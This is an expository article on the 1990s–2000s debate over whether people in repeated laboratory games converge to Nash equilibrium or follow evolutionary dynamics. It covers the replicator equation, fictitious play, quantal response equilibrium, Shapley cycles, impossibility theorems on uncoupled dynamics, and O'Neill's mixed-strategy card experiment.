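# Whether people playing repeated games converge to Nash equilibrium or follow evolutionary dynamics: the debate of the 1990s and 2000s

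## What would it mean for people to play a Nash equilibrium, or to follow evolutionary dynamics?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the 1990s and 2000s, economists tested this concept by having people play the same game repeatedly for money, and they disagreed about the results. Some held that play settles at a Nash equilibrium, given enough rounds. Others held that play is better described as a process of adjustment, in which people drift towards whatever has been paying well and may or may not end at an equilibrium. The best-known equation for this kind of adjustment comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s to explain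 conflict between animals.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each of them, and a payoff for every combination of actions. For two players the payoffs fit in a table, the payoff matrix. Hawk-Dove is a convenient example. Two players want the same thing, and each can fight for it (Hawk) or give way (Dove). Bouchez and Friedman (2000), in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, report sessions in which students played this version:

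| Payoff to a player who chooses | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 8 |
| Dove | 0 | 4 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the opponent does. Here the best response to Hawk is Dove, which gives 0 rather than −2, and the best response to Dove is Hawk, which gives 8 rather than 4. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies that "counters" itself, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes it more plainly as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced them at the same moment. In this game, one player choosing Hawk and the other Dove is an equilibrium, but both choosing Hawk or both choosing Dove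 is not.

Some games are simpler because a player has a dominant strategy, an action that earns more than any alternative whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant for both players, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would earn more if both cooperated.

Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, and Hawk-Dove has an equilibrium of this sort besides the two in which one side gives way. Suppose the opponent plays Hawk with probability p. Then

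- Hawk earns −2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 10p on average;
- Dove earns 0p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p on average;
- Hawk's advantage over Dove is the difference, 4 − 6p.

The advantage disappears when the opponent mixes with p = 2/3. Both actions then earn 4/3, as does any mix of them, so if both players mix this way, neither gains by changing. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can mix. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is mixed.

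This is a little strange as a prediction about people. A player at a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the actions, so choosing one of them half the time would earn the same expected payoff as choosing it two-thirds of the time. The only problem with one-half is that it would give the opponent a reason to change. It is therefore unclear why anyone would arrive at two-thirds and stay there.

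Nash gave two answers. In the first, players who understand the game, and who know that the others understand it, might work out the equilibrium by reasoning. The second, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, appears in his doctoral thesis of the same year, in a passage that *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* reproduces. It assumes a large population of participants for each position in the game. They need not know the game's full structure or reason in any complicated way, but they gather experience of how well the various actions do. A mixed strategy then describes the share of the population playing each action, rather than one player's randomizing. If two-thirds of the population always play Hawk and one-third always play Dove, a player who meets a random opponent faces the equilibrium mixture even though no individual randomizes.

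### Repeating the game, and with whom

Experimenters who want to observe learning have to let people play more than once, so "equilibrium" could refer to either of two games. The stage game is the one people play in each round. The whole series of rounds is also a game, with far more strategies, because what a player does in round ten can depend on everything that happened in rounds one to nine. Playing a stage-game equilibrium in every round is always an equilibrium of this longer game, but there may be others, including some in which people cooperate now because they expect to meet again. Most of the experiments in this debate test for equilibrium of the stage game, so experimenters try to keep people from treating the rounds as one long game, mainly by choosing who plays whom.

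Under fixed pairing, the same two people play each other throughout. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* (Engle-Warnick and Hopkins, 2006) used fixed pairing for its 100-round games because it keeps the pairs independent of one another, which makes individual learning easier to study. The usual objection is that partners who know they will meet again may stop treating each round as a separate game. To make collusion harder, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins told subjects only their own payoffs.

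Random matching draws a new opponent from the group in every round. This weakens the incentive to build a relationship with any one opponent, but it links everyone's behaviour to everyone else's and makes payoffs noisy. In a large group where half play Hawk, for example, Hawk earns 3 on average and Dove earns 2, but each Hawk player gets either −2 or 8 in a given round, so the one-point advantage is hard to notice. Mean matching removes this noise by having each player meet every possible opponent once per round and receive the average payoff. It is the cleanest of these procedures for studying populations, but also the least like ordinary life.

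### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory takes up the mass-action idea and adds a law of motion. It begins with a population and its state, which is the list of shares playing each strategy. In Hawk-Dove one number is enough, the share p that plays Hawk. The best-known law is the replicator equation. In the notation of Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, it reads

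dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, and the left-hand side is its rate of change. A is the payoff matrix, so (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff to strategy i against the current population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff across the whole population. The bracket is therefore the strategy's payoff advantage over the average, and the strategy's share grows or shrinks at a proportional rate equal to that advantage. Multiplying by xᵢ converts the proportional rate into an absolute one, and also means that a strategy nobody uses can never appear.

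With two strategies the equation reduces to a product: p, times 1 − p, times the advantage of the first strategy over the second. For the Hawk-Dove matrix this gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4 − 6p).

At p = 0.5, Hawks earn 3, Doves earn 2 and the average is 2.5. Hawks earn 0.5 more than average, so their share grows at a proportional rate of 0.5. Since that share is 0.5, it rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per unit of time. The formula gives the same result, 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The unit of time is arbitrary, so an experimenter who wants to compare this rate with data has to estimate how many units a round represents.

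The speed at which Hawk's share grows depends on how common Hawks already are as well as on Hawk's advantage over Dove. When only 1 per cent of the population plays Hawk, the advantage is close to its maximum of 4, yet Hawk's share grows at only about 0.04, because there are so few Hawks to multiply or to imitate. Growth is fastest near p = 0.26, at about 0.47, and then slows as the share approaches two-thirds. People who chose the best response to the current population would instead all switch to Hawk whenever p was below two-thirds, however rare Hawks were.

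Economists use evolutionary dynamics to describe how people change strategies, not how they reproduce. Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, pointed out that for economists learning and imitation usually matter more than genes, and that these can follow many different laws. Friedman therefore worked with whole families of dynamics that share a loose requirement that higher-payoff strategies tend to displace lower-payoff ones. The replicator equation is one member of these families, so evidence against it, such as evidence against the speeds it predicts, need not count against the families as a whole.

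All these models assume that players are naive in two senses described in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath, 1997). They do not believe that their own behaviour affects what opponents will do later, and they typically ignore the possibility that opponents are adjusting too. This is reasonable in a large anonymous crowd but much less so when the same two people meet a hundred times, so how fairly an experiment can test evolutionary theory depends on how it matches players.

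### Rest points, stability and evolutionary equilibrium

A rest point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. The Hawk-Dove equation has three, at p = 0, p = 2/3 and p = 1. The points at 0 and 1 exist only because a strategy that nobody plays cannot grow. If everyone plays Dove, nothing changes, but a single Hawk would earn 8 while the Doves earn 4, so Hawks would spread.

Rest points differ in their stability. A rest point is stable if a population that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the population also eventually returns to it. The rest point at two-thirds Hawks is asymptotically stable. If the share of Hawks rises to three-quarters, their advantage becomes 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so the share falls. If it drops to one-half, their advantage is +1, so the share rises. Bouchez and Friedman use the term evolutionary equilibrium for a Nash equilibrium to which payoff-driven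 adjustment returns after a small disturbance.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price defined a related kind of stability without an equation of motion. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions. First, no other strategy T earns more against S than S earns against itself. Second, if T earns just as much against S, then S earns more against T than T earns against itself. The second condition matters for mixed strategies, where every alternative ties on the first. Against an opponent who plays Hawk with some other probability q, a player who plays Hawk with probability two-thirds earns more than a player who also uses q. The difference is (2/3 − q)(4 − 6q) = 6(2/3 − q)², which is positive because q is not two-thirds, so the mixture is evolutionarily stable. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, but some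 asymptotically stable states are not evolutionarily stable.

The prediction for a laboratory group of twelve is eight Hawks. The formula assumes an infinite population, whereas in a group this small it matters that nobody plays against themselves, but eight Hawks is still an equilibrium under mean matching. Each Hawk faces seven Hawks and four Doves and averages 18/11, and would get 16/11 by switching. Each Dove faces eight Hawks and three Doves and averages 12/11, and would get 8/11 by switching. With seven Hawks a Dove would gain by switching, and with nine a Hawk would.

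### Two kinds of convergence

*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of convergence, using terms from Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Play converges in time average if choice frequencies, averaged over all rounds so far, approach the equilibrium frequencies. It converges in behaviour if players come to choose each round with the equilibrium probabilities, independently of past rounds and of each other. The paper uses the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on to explain the difference. Suppose a player in a two-action game should choose each action half the time at equilibrium. The running average of this sequence tends to one-half, but the player is not randomising, and an opponent who noticed the pattern could predict every move.

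Players in equilibrium must choose independently of each other, which is a separate requirement from choosing independently of the past. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins describe a game like rock-paper-scissors in which each player always gives the best response to the opponent's last move. From some starting points, the pair enters a cycle in which each action comes up a third of the time, close to the equilibrium frequencies of 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39, but the two never choose the same action in the same round. Two people who mixed independently at equilibrium would match in about a third of rounds.

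Convergence in behaviour is the stricter standard. It is the natural one for a fixed pair, but it can be the wrong one for a population. If eight people always play Hawk and four always play Dove, the group fails this standard because no individual randomises, yet its shares of Hawks and Doves are exactly those the mass-action reading of Nash predicts. Whether the group "plays Nash" depends on whether the prediction is about each person's behaviour or the share of the group playing each strategy.

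Even under the stricter standard, a failure can be interpreted in more than one way. If choices still depend on earlier rounds when a session ends, play may be moving away from equilibrium, may have come as close as it ever will, or may need more time. Cason and colleagues consider this a serious problem for laboratory work on mixed strategies, because an experiment lasts an hour or two and the theorems concern the long run.

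### Where the two accounts agree and where they part

A stable rest point of the replicator equation is always a Nash equilibrium. If it were not, some strategy would earn more than the population average. The few people who tried it would do better than the rest, the strategy's share would grow, and the population would move away from that point. Friedman proved that the same holds for large classes of dynamics. So when an experimenter finds that a group stays at two-thirds Hawks, both sides can cite the result as support. Even Holt and Roth, who admire Nash's concept, describe an equilibrium used for prediction as a potential stable point of an adjustment process.

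Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation, but it may be unstable, and then the two accounts give different answers. Mailath's example is a version of the stag hunt in which high effort gives a payoff of 5 if the others also work hard and 0 if they do not, while low effort gives 3 regardless. The game has three equilibria: all-high, all-low, and a mixture with three-fifths on high. The Nash concept alone does not determine which one people will play. Under the replicator equation, the outcome depends on where the population starts. It moves to all-high if it starts above three-fifths and to all-low if it starts below, so the mixture is just the boundary between them.

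Under evolutionary dynamics, the outcome can depend as much on how players are divided into populations as on where play begins. If the Hawk-Dove players are split into two groups, and members of each meet only members of the other for the same payoffs, two-thirds Hawks in each group is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer stable. A few extra Hawks in the first group make Dove the better choice in the second, and as Doves increase there, Hawk becomes even more profitable in the first. One group ends up all Hawk and the other all Dove. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) later saw laboratory groups move toward the mixed equilibrium with one population and toward the all-Hawk, all-Dove split with two. The Nash concept alone allows all of these outcomes and doesn't explain why the way players are matched should affect which one occurs.

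The accounts also differ in what they predict about play before it settles. Nash equilibrium specifies only where play ends up, not the path or the speed, so data from the early rounds cannot count for or against it unless someone also claims that people reach equilibrium quickly. An adjustment rule makes a prediction for every round. In its loosest form, it predicts only the direction of change. For example, if six of twelve players are playing Hawk, that number should tend to rise. The replicator equation also predicts how quickly it changes, up to a choice of time scale, which makes the equation much easier to refute.

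And play may never settle. Friedman's example has buyers who either inspect the goods or do not, and sellers who are either honest or cheat. When many sellers cheat, inspecting pays; when many buyers inspect, honesty pays; when most sellers are honest, buyers stop inspecting, and then cheating pays again. With Friedman's payoffs the only Nash equilibrium has half the buyers inspecting and half the sellers honest. Writing p for the share of buyers who inspect and q for the share of honest sellers, the replicator equations are

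dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

A population that starts anywhere else with all four behaviours present circles the equilibrium for ever, without spiralling in or out. Over each full circuit, p and q both average one-half. The first equation makes the logarithm of p/(1 − p) change at the rate 1 − 2q. That logarithm returns to its starting value after a full circuit, so 1 − 2q must average zero, which means q averages one-half. The second equation gives the same result for p. An experimenter who looked only at session averages would report a Nash equilibrium, even though behaviour in the market never stopped changing.

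## Does theory say that learning leads to equilibrium?

Mailath argued that reasoning is not enough to bring players to Nash equilibrium, although game theorists had long defended that equilibrium as the outcome intelligent players would work out for themselves. In the stag hunt, for example, each worker does best by matching the effort of the others. If Bruce expects high effort and works hard, while Sheila expects low effort and does not, both respond sensibly to their expectations, but they are not at an equilibrium. Equilibrium requires correct expectations, and Bruce can know that Sheila is rational without knowing what she expects.

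Players might instead form correct expectations by talking beforehand, since any agreement that everyone believes will hold must be a Nash equilibrium. But people with opposed interests may not agree, and their talks are themselves a game with several equilibria. Some equilibria are obvious, such as stopping at red lights and going on green, but many games have no obvious solution. If players know a theory that uniquely predicts their play, it must also predict a Nash equilibrium, but this argument assumes that they already have such a theory, which is the point in dispute. Mailath concluded that learning is the "least problematic" justification, because people who play a game often enough can observe what others do instead of deducing it. In Mailath's view, people do eventually play Nash equilibrium in a range of settings.

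If play settles, it should settle at a Nash equilibrium, because anywhere else someone could earn more by switching and sooner or later should notice. The same reasoning explains why every stable rest point of the replicator equation is a Nash equilibrium. Mailath allowed for two exceptions: the better strategy may be one that nobody has tried or thought of, and small changes in behaviour unrelated to payoffs may hold play near an equilibrium but not exactly at it. A more important limitation is that the argument covers only play that settles, and whether play settles depends on the game and on how people learn.

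### Three learning rules

Under fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951, a player counts how often opponents have chosen each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities for the next round, and plays a best response. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, write the rule for a large population whose members all share the same beliefs:

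xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γₜ [b(xₜ) − xₜ].

Here xₜ is the belief in round t, a list of probabilities, and b(xₜ) is the best response to it, which everyone plays. After each round, the belief moves a fraction γₜ of the way towards what people have just done. In the classical version, every past round counts equally, so γₜ is 1/(t + 1) and beliefs move less and less as experience accumulates. In the weighted version, the latest round has weight 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, with δ between 0 and 1. In this version, γₜ is always 1 − δ. With δ = 0, players respond only to the last round.

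In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawk's advantage over Dove is 4 − 6p, where p is the probability that the opponent plays Hawk. A player using fictitious play who has seen Hawk in six of ten rounds believes p = 0.6, calculates an advantage of 0.4 and plays Hawk. The same player would choose Hawk every time at p = 0.66 and Dove every time at p = 0.67. Because the player almost never has a reason to randomise, fictitious play does not easily explain how anyone comes to play a mixed strategy.

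Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps therefore proposed a noisy version, stochastic fictitious play, in 1993. Players form beliefs as before but choose better actions only with higher probability. The usual formula is the logit rule,

probability of action i = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ),

where uᵢ is the payoff the player expects from action i and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches an exact best response. With an expected advantage of 0.4, the player above chooses Hawk with probability 0.60 if λ = 1 and 0.98 if λ = 10.

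Noisy fictitious play comes to rest when beliefs match the choices they produce, or x = p(x), where p(x) is the logit probabilities at belief x. This point is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995 and experimenters later used widely to fit data. Players at a QRE make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more, and they correctly expect others to do the same. In Hawk-Dove the QRE has 60 per cent Hawks at λ = 1 and 65.6 per cent at λ = 10, and it approaches the Nash share of two-thirds as λ increases further.

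Reinforcement learning needs no beliefs at all. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, describes a simple form due to John Cross. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If a player uses action k and receives payoff V, then

new xₖ = xₖ + αV(1 − xₖ), and new xₕ = xₕ − αVxₕ for every other action h,

where each x is now the player's own probability of choosing an action and α is a small step. A player who chooses between two actions with equal probability, uses the first and earns 0.8 would, with α = 0.1, choose it next time with probability 0.54. Every payoff is positive, so even a poor result makes an action more likely.

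If both actions always give the same payoff, the replicator equation leaves equal shares unchanged, but a reinforcement learner becomes increasingly likely to repeat its first action and can lock in on either one by chance. According to Weibull, Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that, with small steps, the reinforcement rule follows the replicator equation closely over any finite period, but eventually always settles on pure strategies, whatever the game. Such a rule can settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium, because it may stop trying the action that would do better. Camerer and Ho's experience-weighted attraction model (EWA) includes both reinforcement and fictitious play as special cases.

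### Where learning reaches equilibrium

The oldest positive result is Julia Robinson's 1951 proof that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Later proofs extended the result to most two-player games in which one player has only two actions, and to potential games, in which a single function gives every player's gain from switching actions.

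When the equilibrium is mixed, fictitious play converges only in time average, since each player's choices remain predictable from the past. Noisy fictitious play with classical memory can converge in behaviour, though to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) rather than the Nash equilibrium. Most experiments suggest that players give recent rounds more weight. Cason and colleagues note that play can then come close to equilibrium but always depends somewhat on earlier rounds.

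Evolutionary dynamics also lead to equilibrium in games where repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves a single combination of strategies. If one strategy always earns less than another, the population gradually abandons it. Other strategies may then become dominated and disappear in turn. Players need not know anything about one another's rationality for this to happen.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, obtained a much more general result by assuming far more capable players. These players know their own payoffs and begin with beliefs about the strategies their opponents will use throughout an infinitely repeated game. They update those beliefs by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to them. If the beliefs are compatible with the opponents' actual strategies, players eventually predict the future accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.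 In an earlier version for two players, Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy.

This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because a strategy here is a complete plan for every possible history, and each player's plan depends on that player's beliefs about the other. The assumption therefore already coordinates the players to some extent before the first round. The equilibrium is also one of the repeated game, not necessarily of the stage game. Finally, compatible beliefs do not guarantee even approximate equilibrium play in games with a large but finite number of rounds, and games played in the laboratory are always finite.

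### Rock-paper-scissors

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that fictitious play can fail to converge to equilibrium. In his example, two players each choose among three actions. If they match, both earn nothing. Otherwise one earns 2 and the other 1, and the combination of actions determines who earns more, much as in rock-paper-scissors. The only equilibrium is mixed. If the players start from a mismatch, fictitious play cycles forever in longer and longer runs, and even the average frequencies of their actions never settle.

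A single population playing rock-paper-scissors makes it possible to see what separates the games that converge from those that do not. Let a tie pay 0, a win w and a loss −l, with w and l positive, and write r, p and c for the shares playing rock, paper and scissors. The payoffs are

- rock: wc − lp;
- paper: wr − lc;
- scissors: wp − lr.

These add up to w − l, because the shares add up to one. Weighting each payoff by its share gives the population average, which is (w − l)s, where s = rp + pc + cr. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each share changes at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the average. Adding the three rates gives

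d/dt log(rpc) = (w − l) − 3(w − l)s = (w − l)(1 − 3s).

The sum s reaches its maximum of one-third only when all three shares are equal, so 1 − 3s is positive everywhere else. The product rpc is also largest at equal shares, where it is 1/27, and falls to zero at the edges, where at least one action is absent, so it roughly measures how close the population is to equilibrium. If w exceeds l, the product rises and play spirals in towards equilibrium. If w equals l, the product stays constant and play circles forever. If w is less than l, the product falls and play spirals out towards the edges.

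For instance, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, s is 0.31 and 1 − 3s is 0.07. The logarithm of the product of the shares then rises at a rate of 0.07 if the payoffs are 2 for a win and −1 for a loss, and falls at the same rate if they are 1 and −2. The equilibrium puts one-third on each action in both cases.

To see why, suppose a few extra people start playing rock. They tie against each other and earn 0, while someone who plays each move a third of the time earns (w − l)/3 on average against them. If wins are larger than losses, the mixer does better against the newcomers than they do against each other, which pushes the population back toward the equal mix. If losses are larger, the newcomers do better against each other than the mixer does against them.

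These calculations assume that play changes smoothly, whereas people in an experiment change it in steps from round to round. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three round-by-round models that all become the replicator equation when the steps are small enough. With larger steps, the models behaved very differently, even in simple two-by-two games. So the continuous-time calculations are a good guide only if people adjust gradually.

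### The Shapley polygon and its time average

Fictitious play has nearly the same dividing line as the replicator equation. While rock is the best response, beliefs move towards rock. Rock earns 0 against rock, so the payoff to the best response moves towards 0. The same happens when paper and then scissors become the best response. At the equilibrium, every action earns (w − l)/3. If losses are larger than wins, that payoff is negative, so beliefs must end up somewhere else. If wins are larger, the best payoff falls until it reaches (w − l)/3, the lowest value it can have, and beliefs are then at the equilibrium. The two models differ only when w equals l, where fictitious play converges to the equilibrium and the replicator equation circles it.

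In the unstable case beliefs approach a triangle around the equilibrium. Theorists call it a Shapley triangle, or a Shapley polygon in games with more actions. Benaïm and colleagues work through a game with unequal payoffs:

| Payoff to a player who chooses | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −3 | 1 | 0 |

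At one corner of the triangle, the believed probabilities are 0.60 for rock, 0.10 for paper and 0.30 for scissors. Paper has just become the best response, so beliefs move straight towards paper until its probability reaches 0.67. Scissors then becomes the best response, and its probability rises from 0.11 to 0.69. Rock is next, rising from 0.08 to 0.60, and the cycle repeats.

The time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP, is the average position over one full circuit and can be calculated from the time spent on each side. In continuous time, beliefs approach the current best response at a rate proportional to the distance remaining, so a side on which an action's probability rises from a to b lasts log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] units of time. These times are about 0.84 for rock, 0.99 for paper and 1.06 for scissors. Dividing each by the total gives a TASP of 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37, compared with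 a Nash equilibrium of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41.

Whether average play converges to the TASP depends on memory. With classical beliefs, each new round matters less than the one before, so each cycle takes longer than the last and the average never settles. With weighted beliefs, players cycle at a steady speed. Benaïm and colleagues proved that average play then converges, and that it approaches the TASP as δ approaches 1 and the noise disappears. Their theorem covers a class of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors, played by a large population in which everyone shares the same beliefs. These conditions are strong, but noisy learning also needs limiting conditions to produce Nash equilibrium.

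In this game the TASP is so close to the Nash equilibrium that it is hard to tell from average play which one players follow. Benaïm and colleagues therefore added a fourth action, Dumb, which is never a best response to any single action. In one version, the Nash equilibrium gives Dumb a probability of 17/20 and the TASP gives it zero, a difference large enough to look for in the laboratory. Cycling can also give players higher payoffs than equilibrium. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) reports an experiment using a game in which the payoff is 48 at the Nash equilibrium and averages about 51.1 over the Shapley cycle.

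A QRE can also lie away from the Nash equilibrium, but it is still a steady state, so it does not predict cycles. The two ideas also make different predictions about higher stakes. Under the logit rule, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. In the games with Dumb that Cason and colleagues analyse, higher stakes always bring the QRE closer to Nash. In the unstable version, noisy fictitious play settles at the QRE only while λ is low. Once λ passes a threshold, play cycles, and higher stakes then move average play further from Nash.

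### How general is the failure?

Foster and Young showed in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that even a cleverer learning rule cannot guarantee that players avoid these cycles when they are uncertain about each other's payoffs. A player predicts what an opponent will do and chooses a best response. The opponent observes that choice and may change course, which makes the prediction wrong. In some games this feedback continues indefinitely, and Foster and Young found that the predicted probabilities differ substantially from the true ones for a positive fraction of the time, "no matter what learning rule they use". This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because in such games perfectly rational players cannot all begin with the grain of truth that the theorem requires.

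In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) did not assume that players are rational. They call an adjustment process uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on others' payoffs. The restriction is natural, since it is much easier to see what people do than why they do it. Fictitious play and the replicator equation are both uncoupled. They proved that no uncoupled process of the smooth, deterministic kind they study converges to equilibrium in all games, even among games with only one equilibrium.

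One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions. Each player wants to choose differently from the next, earning about 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. When every mismatch pays exactly 1, in the only equilibrium all three play each action half the time. Player 1's equilibrium probability depends on the payoffs of player 3, who is trying to mismatch player 1. A small change in player 3's payoffs can make it 0.49 or 0.51 while the other two stay at one-half. A process that converges in all these games must keep player 1 at 0.49 in one game and at 0.51 in another once the players reach equilibrium. But player 1's adjustment cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at either value in the original game when the other two are at one-half.

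The same holds for the other two players, so no player's adjustment corrects that player's own deviations. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, which is necessary for the stability that the theorem requires. The positive results for zero-sum and potential games still hold because players in those games can infer something about the others' payoffs from their own.

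*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops even the restriction on information. Its theorem covers every continuous, deterministic process in which the current mixed strategies alone determine the next ones. The proof, given at length in the preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), uses a game related to rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole and the space of all strategy combinations does not, so no such process can draw the whole space onto the loop in the sense the theorem requires. The argument also covers approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, for amounts up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

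The answer depends partly on what "converge" means. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a trivial process reaches equilibrium in every game by picking one Nash equilibrium and moving straight towards it. The 2023 theorem excludes this process by using a stricter standard, under which play must be unable to return to a non-equilibrium point even with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. The original game is also degenerate, which means it depends on exact coincidences among payoffs. In non-degenerate games, processes exist that meet the stricter standard for exact equilibria.

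Moving straight to an equilibrium is hardly learning, though, since the player has to find the equilibrium before taking the first step. Biggar and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in computer science, that each step is hard to compute in the two families of convergent processes they examined. Their conjecture that the same is true of every process that converges in all games remains open.

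These theorems do not rule out learning rules that combine chance with memory, and people can use both. Foster and Young's hypothesis-testing players keep a theory of their opponents until they reject it on the evidence, then try another at random. They spend most of their time near an equilibrium but keep leaving it. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell found that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium with certainty in the long run, wherever one exists. With such rules, players search by trial and error until they find a combination of actions that nobody wants to leave. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the many-player games that have one.

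## Do people mix their choices as equilibrium requires?

Fictitious play converges in time average in every two-person zero-sum game, so if people approach Nash equilibrium anywhere, they should do so there. Experimenters prefer not to take money from their subjects, so they usually run constant-sum games, in which the two payoffs add up to the same positive total. The strategy is the same as in a zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains, the other still loses.

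These games give the theory a fair test because they remove other reasons for departing from equilibrium. Players cannot gain anything by cooperating, even if they meet a hundred times. Equilibrium is also the safest way to play. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player has a strategy, called a minimax strategy, that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. He also proved that the opponent can prevent the player from getting more. Two players who both use minimax strategies are at a Nash equilibrium, so even someone with no idea what the opponent will do has a reason to play it. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) note in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* that when the only equilibrium is mixed, players have less reason to settle on a single action early, so their choices vary enough for experimenters to compare theories.

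### O'Neill's card game

Early experiments gave the theory so little support that laboratory tests had almost ceased by the mid-1960s, as Barry O'Neill recalled in *Comments on Brown and Rosenthal's Reexamination* (1991). In 1987 O'Neill ran a new test using a game in which each player holds an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and both show one card at the same time. The first player wins if both show Jokers or if they show two different number cards (the Ace counts as a number card), and the second player wins otherwise.

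Suppose the second player shows the Joker with probability q and the three number cards equally often. The first player then wins with probability q by showing the Joker and 2(1 − q)/3 by showing a number card. These probabilities are equal when q = 0.4. A similar calculation gives 0.4 for the first player too, so at equilibrium both players show the Joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent.

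At equilibrium the first player wins 40 per cent of rounds, and the second player cannot reduce this. If the second player shows a Joker, the first wins only by showing a Joker too, which happens 40 per cent of the time. If the second player shows a number card, the first wins with either of the other two number cards, which together also come up 40 per cent of the time. If the first player instead showed all four cards equally often, the second could win three-quarters of the rounds by always showing the Joker.

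The game has only two outcomes, so players who prefer winning to losing should maximise their chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Earlier experimenters had to assume that subjects valued money in proportion to its amount. Having only two outcomes also removes the usual problem with fixed pairing because, as Walker and Wooders (2001) note in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, the only equilibrium of the whole series is for both players to mix in these proportions in every round, regardless of what happened before.

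O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each, always against the same opponent, with five cents going to the winner of each round. The lecture slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* give the average frequencies:

| Percentage of rounds | Ace | Two | Three | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| First players | 22.1 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 36.2 |
| Second players | 22.6 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 42.6 |

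All the averages are within four percentage points of the prediction. This was an impressive result for a theory that specifies exact probabilities and had done badly in earlier experiments.

### Patterns behind the averages

Averages can match the equilibrium even if no individual plays it. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed O'Neill's data to see how individual players chose from round to round. For each player, they estimated an equation that predicts whether that player will show the Joker. Its inputs are the player's own last two choices, the opponent's choices in the current round and the two before it, and whether both players showed Jokers together in either of those earlier rounds. If both players mix independently at equilibrium, none of these inputs should help predict the player's choice.

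The lecture slides report that 48 per cent of players showed a significant dependence on their own earlier choices, 30 per cent on the opponent's earlier choices and 38 per cent on earlier outcomes. In a joint test of all the effects, 62 per cent of players failed. But only 8 per cent made choices related to what the opponent did in the same round. Many players therefore had habits that an observer with the full data could detect, but their opponents rarely anticipated them.

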